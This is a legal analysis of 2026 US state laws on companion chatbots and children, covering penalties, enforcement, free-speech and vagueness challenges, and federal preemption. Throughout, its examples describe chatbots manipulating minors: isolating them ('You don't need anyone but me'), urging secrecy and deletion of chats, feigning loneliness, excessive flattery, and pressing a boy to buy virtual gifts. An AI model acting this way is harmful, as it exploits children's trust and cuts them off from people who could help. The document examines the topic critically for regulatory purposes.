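Colorado chatbot operators might also ask for time to fix a violation before the state sues. Until 2030, a separate act on automated decisions gives companies 60 days' notice and a chance to correct a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The National Law Review notes an exception for knowing or repeated violations. That act and the chatbot act are in the same part of Colorado's code, so an operator could argue that the 60 days apply to chatbots too.

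### What New York can take from an operator

The New York attorney general does not have to show that an operator was careless. The New York State Senate's text also allows a suit when an operator "is about to" break the law, so the attorney general could try to stop a companion app before its release. The Associated Press lists shutting down a chatbot as a possible consequence.

A court can order an operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A precedent is a 2022 federal children's privacy case, in which the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to delete data its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent and to destroy algorithms built with that data. Losing a model could cost an operator far more than a $25,000 penalty.

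S9051B mainly restricts what a chatbot does, not which conversations an operator may collect, so the attorney general would have to explain why a child's chats were "unlawfully obtained". The best argument is probably that the child wrote them in response to a forbidden feature, such as the chatbot pretending to be lonely. Even if that argument succeeded, an operator that rents its model from another company may have no algorithm of its own to destroy.

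An order to surrender profits is a weak remedy against a start-up that has never been profitable. Refunds are more useful because they are based on what users paid, but they don't help children who used a free app.

The attorney general can also add features to the banned list, which helps if operators replace a banned line with a new one that has the same effect. This power covers only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors about the chatbot's nature, so it may not extend to the cliffhangers that kept adults talking in the Harvard experiments.

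### A boy who spent $200 and a girl who lost her friends

Washington's HB 2225 makes every violation of its rules an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which already lets people sue. HB 2225 itself has no separate section on private suits. Hunton points out that most privacy laws don't give individuals a right to sue.

A private claim under that act has five elements, which the Washington Supreme Court sets out in FindLaw's *Panag v. Farmers Insurance Company of Washington*:

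1. an unfair or deceptive act or practice;
2. in trade or commerce;
3. that affects the public interest;
4. an injury to the plaintiff's business or property;
5. a causal link between the act and the injury.

If a family proves a violation of HB 2225, it has also established three of the five elements of a claim under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, namely an unfair or deceptive act, in trade or commerce, that affects the public interest. The family must still prove an injury to "business or property" and show that the violation caused it. According to Stritmatter, a Washington law firm, "business or property" excludes physical and emotional injuries and the medical bills that follow from them.

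The law forbids chatbots from isolating children but doesn't let a child recover damages for the isolation. If a chatbot persuades a girl to drop her friends and her parents pay for a year of therapy, she can't recover damages for her loneliness or the therapy bills. If a chatbot instead persuades a boy to spend $200 on virtual gifts to keep their relationship alive, he has a straightforward claim because he has lost property.

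Her parents might have another way to sue. The court in *Panag* held that a plaintiff need not have been the company's customer, and it let a claim proceed in which the losses included parking, postage and a lawyer's advice about a misleading debt notice. Parents who paid someone to recover deleted chats could argue that they had a similar loss. Washington's *RCW 19.86.090* lets a successful plaintiff recover actual damages and legal fees and obtain an injunction, and a court may triple the damages. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* puts the cap on that increase at $25,000. For a family that lost $300, the legal fees and the injunction would matter more than the damages.

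California reverses the two children's positions. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, a child who claims financial harm must have lost more than $1,000, so the boy's $200 loss is not enough. A child who claims emotional harm must have suffered "serious emotional distress", which California courts usually take to mean distress that an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with. A girl who stopped going to school would probably meet that test, but one who only felt lonelier might not.

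California's act gives the attorney general and a harmed child an express right to seek an injunction, but gives no such right to other public prosecutors. A harmed 14-year-old could therefore use that right to ask a court to make an operator change its chatbot. A district attorney seeking the same order would have to rely on the act's catch-all for "any other relief the court deems proper".

### The same reply, sent to 200 children

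Suppose a chatbot tells 200 children in New York and 200 in California "You don't need anyone but me," three times each. That makes 600 replies in each state, all caused by one badly designed feature. Suppose also that the California operator failed to take reasonable measures, since otherwise it has broken no duty.

| What counts as a violation | New York | California, negligent | California, intentional |
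|---|---|---|---|
| The design feature | $25,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Each child | $5 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Each reply | $15 million | $3 million | $9 million |

These are maximums, and a court could impose much less. New York's highest figure is 600 times its lowest, while California's highest figure for negligence is only three times its lowest. The ranges differ because California's penalty applies "per affected child," which multiplies it by 200 even if a court treats the whole episode as one violation.

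New York's text best supports counting one violation per child. The law forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user", in the singular, so providing the same feature to 200 users looks like 200 violations. An operator would argue that it provided one feature once to everybody. Counting each reply as a violation fits the wording least well, because the law forbids providing the feature, and a reply is only evidence that the feature exists.

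The number of violations could also be much higher than 200, because a child can have access to an unsafe feature without ever receiving the isolating reply. If 20,000 minors in New York used the chatbot, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. Adults could count as well, since the ban protects everyone whose age the operator has not properly checked.

California's text best supports treating the inadequate safeguards as one violation and multiplying by the number of children affected, which gives $1 million or $3 million. The duty is to take reasonable measures, so the violation is the inadequate safeguards rather than each sentence that gets past them. "Affected" probably means the children who received the reply, though a prosecutor could argue that it includes every child the weak safeguards exposed to it. An operator is more likely to face the higher penalty if its records show that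 it knew about the replies and decided not to stop them.

Colorado's House version would have counted every output as a separate violation, for a total of $3 million. The state's general consumer law instead counts each consumer, so the penalty for 200 children could reach $4 million. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about counting violations in Oregon, whose law does not define the term, so claims may accumulate with each breach.

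### How anyone would find out

A penalty deters an operator only if someone is likely to discover the violation. For an operator who sees a 2% chance of being caught, a $5 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. Replies that isolate a child are hard to detect because the child reads them in private, and the chatbot may also have told the child to delete them.

Parents are the most obvious people to check a child's chats. A parent in California can ask a company for a minor child's personal information under the state's general privacy law, which Adam's Law preserves, and the company normally has 45 days to answer. The request can recover chats the child deleted from a phone, if the company kept them. But the privacy law covers only companies above certain thresholds for revenue or data. And a parent must suspect something before asking, so requests work better for investigating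 a serious problem than for finding one. They also let a controlling parent read a teenager's most private conversations.

California's duty to preserve conversations about self-harm begins only when the operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat, or learns that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. If the operator connects the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, and the child does not come to serious harm, the duty never begins. This gives an operator that wants to keep fewer records a reason to prefer the crisis line. The duty also doesn't cover conversations that cut a child off from friends but show no sign of self-harm.

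#### Complaints

New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints. California's has until 1 January 2028 to set one up, six months after most of the duties begin. From July 2027, operators in California must also let third parties, such as a teacher who sees a worrying chat on a pupil's phone, report incidents directly to them. The enacted text does not require operators to answer these reports or pass them on to the attorney general, although a California State Senate press release described the mechanism as "overseen by the Attorney General".

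Complaints are cheap to collect, and several similar ones can reveal a pattern in what each family would take for bad luck. But they come only from people who have already found a child's conversations with a chatbot, and a child who thinks of the chatbot as her best friend is unlikely to report it.

#### Reports and audits

Regular reports don't depend on complaints, but most don't measure whether chatbots isolate children. Washington's operators must publish how many crisis referrals they made, and Colorado's must report the same number to the attorney general from July 2027. A chatbot could make thousands of referrals and still tell children to avoid their friends. Colorado's act also lets the attorney general request further measures of whether safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists the content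 of these reports as one reason for writing rules that the act does not require. It would be useful for the reports to include the number of isolating replies per million and the method used to count them.

California's audits mainly cover an operator's procedures. The operator writes the summary that goes to the attorney general, and an officer attests that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and if the summary leaves out a problem, the attorney general may not know there is cause to ask. The documents will still be useful if a complaint starts an investigation, because operators must keep them for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards.

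#### Employees and decoys

Employees may see evidence that parents can't, such as an internal chart showing that isolating replies increased after an update. That evidence could also prove that a violation was intentional. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Instagram in 2021 showed how much regulators can learn from internal research about harm to teenagers. The acts in New York, California and Washington contain no whistleblower provisions, so employees must rely on general employment law. California law protects workers who report suspected violations to a government agency, but doesn't guarantee that another AI company will hire them.

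Investigators can also pose as children, as New Mexico's attorney general did before suing Meta in 2023. Decoy accounts are probably the best way to find isolating replies, because no child has to come forward or have private conversations exposed. They suit New York's law particularly well, because an operator that gives an unsafe feature to an unchecked account breaks the law no matter who uses the account. In California, a decoy is not an "affected child", so the test could support an injunction but would not by itself lead to a penalty.

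### Should families be able to sue?

New York's legislators removed individuals' right to sue, which the tracking service BillTrack50 had listed in its summary of the bill. The signed law still has a definition left over from that right. It defines a "responsible party" to include any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but doesn't use the term anywhere else.

The best argument for private suits is their record so far. Families sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025, before any state had enforced a rule about companion chatbots and children. Their complaints made actual conversations public, and legislators relied on them. An attorney general has a limited budget, many other responsibilities and sometimes an election to win, and may never take up the case of one isolated child. Damages could also pay for that child's treatment, which a penalty paid to the state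 would not do.

Companies object to private lawsuits mainly because the rules are vague. An attorney general can ignore a chatbot that writes "Great question!", but a law firm looking for clients might sue over it. Defending even a weak case is expensive, so a small company might settle or stop serving minors. Courts could also interpret the same clause differently, while a single enforcement office can publish guidance and choose cases that clarify the law. Private settlements also often keep the facts confidential, and those between families and Character.AI left no ruling that another family or operator could use.

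How serious this objection is depends on what families have to prove. LexBlog reports that Oregon's bill offered statutory damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of a loss. If a law combined such damages with New York's broad ban on flattery, it could become profitable to sue over harmless sentences. California requires actual harm and sets no fixed sum, so a lawyer has little reason to bring a case about mild praise.

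California's compromise is better. New York could adopt something similar without allowing private suits over everything on its list, for example by letting children sue when a chatbot seriously harms them by encouraging secrecy, isolation or self-harm. Families in New York can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence, as the Raines did in California, but they must persuade a court that the operator owed the child a duty.

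### What regulators have done so far

The relevant duties in all four states begin in 2027, so regulators have had to use older laws. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their companions' effects on children and how they earn money from engagement. The orders are part of a study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Such a study imposes no penalty, though the answers can lead to an investigation. A similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the FTC's orders in December 2020 to its staff report in September 2024.

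States have gone further and sued chatbot companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children. The Associated Press reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer-protection laws. States can bring such suits without a chatbot law, but under a general consumer law they usually have to persuade a judge that a particular practice was unfair or deceptive. From January, Washington will only have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable measures against a practice on the list.

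Italy's data protection authority acted earlier than any of them. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because a chatbot that influences users' moods could be risky for children and emotionally fragile people. But the authority could punish only violations of data protection law, so the €5 million fine it imposed in 2025 was for processing data without a proper legal basis, providing inadequate privacy information and having no effective age checks.

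### When the company has no money

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, a buyer won its platform in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, and the sale still needs court approval. Penalties under the new laws did not cause the bankruptcy, since none of those laws was yet in force. But a large penalty may mean little in practice if a company is worth too little to pay it. At New York's maximum of $25,000 per child, violations involving about 1,300 children would use up the entire sale price.

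When a company is liquidated, American bankruptcy law generally pays government penalties only after ordinary creditors, so that fines don't reduce what suppliers or injured families recover. A state can usually continue a suit to stop unlawful conduct, but it can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. A buyer at a bankruptcy auction typically acquires the business free of most claims against the seller. It could therefore run the same chatbot characters without paying for what they told children before the sale, although it would have to comply with the new laws.

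New York's law addresses part of this problem. It requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would prevent the state from recovering what it is owed. This helps against a parent company that puts a risky chatbot in a subsidiary with no assets, but not against an independent start-up that has run out of money. Legislators could require companies that offer companion apps to carry liability insurance, which would provide some money to compensate injured children and give insurers a reason to examine the product. However, the premiums might keep small companies out of the market.

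Bankruptcy also puts children's conversations up for sale. In November, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that the states had objected to the sale. Character.AI now plans to give the buyer its users' data but leave out the accounts and data of under-18s. That protects children from a new owner they never chose, but it leaves a failed company in charge of chats that may be the only evidence of what its chatbots told them. California's duty to preserve such records does not begin until July 2027. Families who may still want to sue should ask the bankruptcy court to have the chats kept under seal before anyone deletes them.

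## Free speech, vague wording and federal preemption

If a state sues a chatbot operator over replies that isolate children, the operator can dispute the facts or argue that the law is invalid because it censors speech, its wording is too vague to show what it forbids, or federal law overrides it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged New York's S9051B on these grounds, so the best guides are rulings on other laws and products.

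The argument from the First Amendment, which bars federal and state governments from abridging free speech, has four premises:

1. A chatbot's output is protected speech, or users have a right to receive it.
2. The chatbot laws restrict that output because of its content.
3. Laws that restrict speech because of its content face strict scrutiny, which means the state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to.
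4. The chatbot laws fail that test.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025, in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. The company behind Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she wrote that the company had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

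Judge Conway only declined to hold that the output of language models is speech, but Courthouse News reported this as a finding that language models are not speech. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she also qualified her ruling with the words "at this stage". Goldman thinks that strings of words are obviously speech, and that the only sensible question for the court was whose speech they were. The case settled before any appeals court considered the matter.

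Later cases also have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In the same month as *Garcia*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely called an embezzler. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and never reached the First Amendment question (Dobson Santiago, 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*). In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts. In a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

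Companies can argue for free speech protection based on both the public's right to receive information and a developer's right to editorial control, which covers its choice of training data, training goals and guardrails (Barthold 2026, *AI + 1A*). TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued against protection in *Garcia*, saying that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates it statistically.

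An operator accused of isolating a child would find it awkward to argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as an exercise of editorial control. If the operator tells the court that "You don't need anyone but me" was a malfunction its filters should have caught, it can hardly also claim that the sentence was an expressive choice.

The argument from users' rights avoids this problem. Dobson Santiago cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Americans had a right to read it, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no rights to assert. Similarly, a girl who asks ChatGPT whether her school may search her phone has an interest in the answer even if nobody wrote it. The first premise is therefore probably true of most chatbot output.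 It is harder to accept when the output hurts the person whose rights the company invokes. Goldman, a critic of the *Garcia* ruling, admits feeling uneasy about celebrating a right to receive messages to which a boy was allegedly addicted.

### Rules about words and rules about design

States answer the second premise by saying that they regulate a product's design. Conway drew a similar line when she allowed product-liability claims about defects in the Character.AI app, such as its lack of age checks, but not about "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. Dobson Santiago defends the distinction but concedes that it is hardest to apply in the cases that matter most. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the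 defect is what the chatbot writes.

The distinction between design and content holds for California's time limits and its default settings for memory and notifications, which apply whatever the chatbot writes. A court would probably treat those rules as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. But deciding whether a chatbot encouraged secrecy or flattered a child requires reading what it wrote. New York calls the outputs on its list "design features", though that label is unlikely to change how a court classifies the rule.

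Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have already challenged California's limits on personalised feeds for minors as a content-based restriction, and that the attorney general's office responded that the companies used addictive design features. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, according to the critical account in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). That ruling would help a state defend a ban on push notifications more than a ban on particular replies, because a chatbot writes its replies rather than just recommending them.

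States can also argue that they are regulating deceptive commerce. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so states can punish false advertising. A chatbot that tells a boy their relationship will end unless he buys it a virtual gift is making a misleading sales pitch, so the clauses on such spending are fairly safe. A chatbot's statement on a free app that "I get lonely when you go" is harder to classify as commercial speech, because courts usually reserve that term for speech that proposes a transaction. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI may test the limits of this argument. The complaint alleges that the service's human-like design and weak safeguards violated consumer-protection law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

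Mandatory notices raise a separate problem because they force companies to speak. According to a complaint that the internet trade group NetChoice (2026) filed against a similar law in Minnesota, a federal court in 2025 blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to show warnings to minors, and the state appealed. A notice such as "You are talking to an AI" is easier to defend than those warnings because states have more freedom to require plain, undisputed facts. California's warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion.

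### What states may keep from children

The third and fourth premises depend partly on how far states may protect children from speech that adults may hear. The Supreme Court has long let states keep some sexual material from minors. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". It applied strict scrutiny and found that California's studies showed a correlation between the games and harm but did not show that the games caused it.

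*Brown* is a serious problem for any state that defends its law as a way to protect children's friendships. The evidence that chatbots displace those friendships is also mostly correlational, and much of it comes from adults. A state could answer that a game tells a story, while a chatbot claims a relationship with a particular child and gives her advice about her mother. That difference is real, but the Court in *Brown* was unpersuaded that interactivity made games special. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Nebraska social media law, makes the industry's historical argument by listing books, films, television and rock music among the things that people once accused of endangering the young.

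Companies may also cite *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which NetChoice quotes in the Minnesota case for the principle that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". In *Chiles*, a counsellor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The case therefore concerned private conversation with a child, which is closer to a chatbot than a video game is, but the counsellor was a human being with her own right to speak.

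The states' best recent precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring certain websites to check visitors' ages before showing them sexual material that is obscene for minors (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less stringent test than it had used for a federal law in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). To pass that test, a law must advance important interests "unrelated to the suppression of free speech" without burdening substantially more speech than necessary (quoted in Hogan Lovells, *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content*).

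*Paxton* directly supports the clauses on sexually explicit output. It supports the other clauses much less, because the Court started from the fact that children have no right to see the material at issue. Texas could therefore burden adults slightly to keep children from seeing it. Nobody has established that children have no right to hear a chatbot's opinion of their essay, so New York can't assume this when it defends age checks for adults.

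Some courts have nevertheless allowed limits on minors' access to ordinary social media. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). The order did not decide whether the law was valid, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the order, wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors on social media. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, presents that decision as a victory for moral panic. In Arkansas, by contrast, NetChoice got one state law permanently blocked in March 2025 and another temporarily blocked that December.

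### Secrecy, flattery and opinions

Much will therefore depend on the individual clause, and three of New York's show how different the outcomes could be.

The ban on encouraging secrecy about the chatbot could survive strict scrutiny. A company would argue that "Don't tell your mum about us" is speech, that a character in a teenage novel may say it, and that the state forbids it purely for its message. The company may be right on all three points, but adults cannot help a child with a danger they don't know about, and the state can show this without proving that chatbots displace friendships. The ban also takes very little away from the child, because a chatbot may still explain that teenagers deserve privacy or describe the arguments for and against reading a daughter's diary. Parental controls are not an adequate substitute if the chatbot is teaching the child to get round them.

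The main weakness of New York's clause is that it has no exception for a child whose parent is violent. A company could argue that the state has forbidden advice that protects children, and that California's saving clause proves a narrower law was possible.

New York's clause on flattery would let a chatbot tell a boy that his poem is dull, but telling him that it is wonderful would risk breaking the law. A company could call this viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as the most suspect kind of content rule. New York could answer that it has a strong interest in stopping companies from winning children's trust with false praise. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports that answer, because flattering responses increased people's trust in an AI system. But the clause covers sincere praise as well as false praise, while California and Washington limit theirs to excessive praise.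 Ambrose goes further and advises legislators not to "scapegoat" sycophancy at all. That is too dismissive given the evidence, but a court could accept that sycophancy does harm and still find New York's clause far too broad.

The clause on personal opinions is easier to defend than the one on flattery, because a chatbot can still express the same idea without framing it as an opinion of its own. For example, a chatbot that may not write "I think the second paragraph is weak" may still write "The second paragraph is weak." The state can add that a chatbot has no personal opinions, so the framing misleads children into giving its output the weight of a friend's judgement. A company would reply that a notice would correct that mistake while restricting less speech. The Business Council similarly complained that, under an earlier draft, an operator could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed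 in every interaction that it was an AI.

The opinion clause may also make chatbots sound more certain than they should, because a chatbot that avoids "I think" loses a common way to signal uncertainty. A developer can teach it to write "The evidence is mixed" instead, but the state would have trouble explaining how a less cautious sentence protects a child.

If a court struck down the flattery clause, the ban on encouraging secrecy would survive, because under S9051B the invalidity of one part does not affect the others. Companies will also find it hard to get the whole law struck down. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone who challenges a law on its face must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. New York's bans on sexual material and on promoting suicide have several applications that few judges would want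 to block.

### "Excessive praise", "sycophancy" and "self-isolate"

Even a law that restricts only unprotected speech can be too vague. Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this requirement more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what a law forbids will also avoid speech it allows. They are more lenient when the penalties are civil, or when the law punishes only people who were at fault. Hard cases do not make a law too vague if most cases are clear.

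The phrase "excessive praise" is likely to survive a vagueness challenge in California and Washington. It clearly covers calling an ordinary limerick the greatest poem ever written, but not saying "Well done." California also gives a standard of comparison by requiring that the praise be out of proportion. It penalizes only negligent or intentional violations, so an engineer who draws the line in a sensible but debatable place is unlikely to be penalized.

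New York's use of "sycophancy" is more doubtful. The word means grovelling flattery in everyday English but something different in AI research, and S9051B does not define it. An earlier draft covered a chatbot that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety, and in June CCIA criticised even that as too subjective. The enacted clause drops the comparison with safety, which was the only guide to how much flattery was too much, and covers any output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user".

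CCIA also warned that a ban on encouraging children to "self-isolate" could forbid basic public health warnings. The objection has some basis, because since the Covid pandemic many people have used the word to mean staying at home with an infection. But a judge would read it together with the rest of clause (j), which covers secrecy and not seeking help, and would conclude that it concerns social withdrawal. A chatbot could therefore tell a boy with flu to stay home from school without breaking the ban. Advice to skip a single party is harder to classify.

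A test based on harmful effects can be just as unclear. One of the Arkansas laws that NetChoice is challenging would prohibit design features that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media or develop an eating disorder, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A platform can't know in advance which features will have those effects on which users. Legislators who replace a list of forbidden outputs with a test of emotional dependence would face the same complaint.

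### What the attorney general could fix

New York's attorney general can remove much of the vagueness by regulation. The rules could define sycophancy as agreeing with a child against the evidence, exclude medical advice from the meaning of "self-isolate" and give examples of permitted encouragement. When courts judge whether a law is too vague, they consider how the enforcing agency has narrowed it. Colorado's draft rules, which list behaviours to test for, show how specific such guidance can be.

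Regulations can clarify an unclear word in a law but can't rewrite a clear one, so an agency would struggle to narrow a ban on all flattery to a ban on excessive flattery. The power to add new features to the list also makes compliance less predictable. The Business Council complained that it would create a "continuously moving compliance target". The text allows the attorney general to make rules before the law takes effect, but in early December less than a month remained, so operators may have to begin complying without them.

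### Suits against neighbouring laws

No one has sued over S9051B yet, but someone probably will. In November 2026 NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires warning labels on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It has also sued to block the state's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). AI developers are willing to sue too. In July xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, a ban that Masnick and Gellis describe in *Strict scrutiny stories* as a badly drafted law against a bad product.

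The suit over the SAFE for Kids Act could affect chatbots because S9051B requires operators to check ages by methods allowed under that act and its regulations. If a court blocked those regulations, operators could still follow the interim rules in S9051B. But if a court ruled that age checks burden adults too heavily, operators could use that ruling to argue against the interim rules too. Companies have less reason to hurry in California, where most of the duties in Adam's Law don't begin until July 2027.

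### How federal law could displace the state rules

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can override state rules expressly. Courts can also infer that Congress meant to do so if federal law leaves no room for state rules on a subject, if a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

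Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws, but it is poorly suited to chatbots because they compose their own replies. An operator might invoke it for a possessive character that a user designed, but the user wrote only the character's description, not what it later told a child.

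A president cannot override state law by executive order. Donald Trump's December 2025 order instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws but leave lawful child-safety protections in place. That exception applies only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a chatbot law. Such a suit would be politically awkward, and it would need a legal ground, such as the First Amendment or a conflict with an existing federal statute.

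In Congress, a House committee approved the KIDS Act package in the spring of 2026. It is unrelated to the European proposal of the same name. According to IAPP, the package's chatbot bill, the SAFE Bots Act, would create a federal standard with disclosure, mental health safeguards and a mandatory break after three hours of uninterrupted use. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. Ambrose calls that bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents.

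The effect of a federal standard on state laws depends on whether Congress makes it a floor or a ceiling. A floor would let California keep its limit of one hour per session. Under a ceiling, a child in California might be able to talk to a chatbot for three hours before a break, and states might lose their clauses on secrecy and isolation with no federal equivalent to replace them.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically displaces the state laws on chatbots and children. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Operators can therefore expect to have to comply with the state laws that take effect on 1 January.

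### A patchwork, or states filling a gap

Companies want a single federal rule mainly because the state laws differ. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without giving children meaningful protection. The complaint has some force. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you" probably complies in California but may break the law in New York, and the states also differ in how they define a companion, what rules they set on memory and what reports they require. A large company can maintain a separate version for each state, but a small one may apply the strictest rule everywhere, and New York's law would then limit how its chatbot can praise children in other states.

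That burden alone is unlikely to invalidate the laws. The Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's standards for pork sold in the state even though farmers elsewhere produced nearly all of it. S9051B also limits its reach by treating conduct as outside New York if the user is physically outside the state.

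States reply that there is no federal rule for their laws to disrupt. ABC News reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and that governors acknowledged the federal government could do more than they could. A state that waited for Congress would have little more than general consumer law to protect its children.

This is a good answer to the demand that states stop, but it doesn't justify every difference between their laws. States could remove much of the cost to small companies by agreeing on definitions and testing methods, even if they still disagreed about how strict the duties should be. Ambrose would rather have Congress require phones and computers to offer an optional child flag, which a parent could set once and apps would have to respect. That would simplify age checks across the country and spare adults from proving their age. It would not protect a child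 whose parents never set the flag, and because the flag only identifies the user as a child, someone would still have to decide what a chatbot may write to children.
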